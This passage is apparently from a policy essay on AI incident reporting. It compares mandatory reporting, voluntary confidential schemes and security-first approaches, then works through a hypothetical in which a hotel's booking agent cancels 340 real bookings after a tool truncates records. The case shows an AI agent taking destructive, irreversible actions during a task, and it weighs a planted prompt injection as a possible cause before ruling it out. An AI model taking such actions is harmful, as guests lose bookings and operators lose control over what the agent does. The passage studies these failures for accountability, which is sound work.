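People who want more incident reporting disagree about who should run it. Some favour a legal duty to report, backed by an investigative body like the NTSB. Others prefer voluntary reporting without punishment, and McGregor wants governments to start with security incidents only.

The argument for a legal duty to report is that companies with embarrassing incidents are the least likely to volunteer them. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, after which complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The results suggest that a duty to report changes what companies do, but they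 do not show that the companies named the right causes. Checking the causes requires someone with the power to demand records and test the companies' explanations, which is the reason for having an investigation body.

A duty can also backfire because, as Wei and Heim note, companies that expect their reports to turn up in court may deliberately keep fewer records, leaving investigators with less evidence than before. The NTSB's protection from damages suits would help, but it covers the board's reports and would not by itself protect a company's own files. An investigation body could also examine only a few cases, because the OECD's monitor alone adds about 29 entries a day and the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash.

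Supporters of voluntary reporting usually point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1975 it has received more than two million reports, many about hazards that had not yet hurt anyone. NASA runs it and has no power over airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish people. Legal reporting duties mostly cover serious incidents, but near misses are also worth collecting because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

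But the aviation scheme has not transferred easily. When the American railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim are unsure whether the model would suit AI companies, because they compete fiercely and have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the other aviation programmes.

Confidentiality also makes causes harder to check. If the scheme removes the names of the company, product and model to protect the reporter, it removes several of the details that Wang and colleagues needed to reconstruct incidents. A confidential scheme is therefore better for finding new hazards than for establishing why a particular incident happened.

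Starting with security incidents would be easier because governments are used to collecting reports of them and companies object less. By contrast, as McGregor points out, the American agency that collects information on consumer product hazards struggled to get that authority, and people still dispute it.

The main disadvantage of starting with security, apart from missing most accidents, is secrecy. Wei and Heim explain that details of a security flaw can help attackers, whereas people need details of a safety hazard to learn from it. Officials who start with security would have good reasons to keep causes confidential, and might then apply the same rules to accidents, where those reasons are much weaker.

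All three approaches cost money and put privacy at risk. In cybersecurity, 22 American federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap, so a company may have to describe one break-in several times. A single form that officials pass on to the right agency would reduce this burden. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in logs even after a company has removed the names, so the full logs should stay with the company or a small group of investigators.

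The best way to find causes is probably to combine two reporting systems. Companies would have to report a short list of severe incidents to a body that can demand logs and run tests but cannot fine anyone. A separate organisation would take confidential reports of near misses. Governments could begin with security incidents, as long as the law sets a date for adding accidents. Nobody appears to have tried this combination for AI, so the case for it depends mostly on experience in aviation.

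### One incident in three reports

Suppose the hotel group decides to publish what it learns about its cancelled bookings, although no law requires it to.

On day 2, the group first describes the events. An employee asked the agent to cancel test bookings left over from staff training, and the agent cancelled about 400 real ones, a figure the group marks as "estimated". The group gives the versions of the model and the booking tool, and says it has kept the system prompt but not yet published it. It has switched off the agent, suspended the deletion of logs and not repaired anything. It lists three possible causes. A local newspaper blames a hacker, an engineer suspects a model update from the previous week, and the employee points out that nobody had to confirm the cancellations.

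**Day 15.** The log records 340 lost bookings, so the group strikes out "about 400" and dates the correction. The log also contains everything the agent read, which included no outside instructions. This rules out the newspaper's theory, which depends on a planted instruction.

The engineers find that the booking tool had cut long records short, removing the field that marks a guest as real, which may have caused the incident. Another 90 real bookings had records short enough to arrive complete, and the agent left all of them alone. This is good evidence that the model update isn't the full explanation, since the same updated model handled both groups. The update may still have made the agent worse at dealing with missing fields, so it remains "possible" until the developer provides the older version for a test. A receptionist also remembers a smaller mix-up in the spring.

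By day 60, the group has rebuilt the task. The agent cancels real bookings in 8 of 20 runs with shortened records and in none of 20 with complete records. The older model cancels them in 7 of 20 runs with shortened records, but 20 runs are too few to show whether the update mattered. The group therefore runs each version 200 times with shortened records. The new model cancels real bookings in 80 runs and the old one in 82. The update could still have raised the rate by up to about 9 percentage points, but most of the harm would have happened without it.

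To test the confirmation step, the group shows ten employees at another hotel a request to cancel 340 bookings, and nine of them stop it. The employees know it is a test and may be more careful than they would be on a busy afternoon, so the group grades the missing step "probable".

| Candidate cause | Day 2 | Day 15 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider planted an instruction | Possible | Contradicted | Contradicted |
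| The tool cut records short | Not yet suspected | Probable | Established |
| The model update | Possible | Possible | Contradicted |
| Nobody had to confirm the cancellations | Possible | Possible | Probable |
| Nobody followed up the spring mix-up | Not yet known | Possible | Cannot be determined |

An outside engineer reads the full log and repeats the tests, and the group publishes a copy of the log without the guests' names. The spring mix-up stays unresolved because the log from that day no longer exists. An email confirms that a manager heard about it, but following it up would have prevented the later loss only if the same fault caused both. The group repairs the tool, adds a confirmation step and now keeps its logs for a year instead of 30 days.
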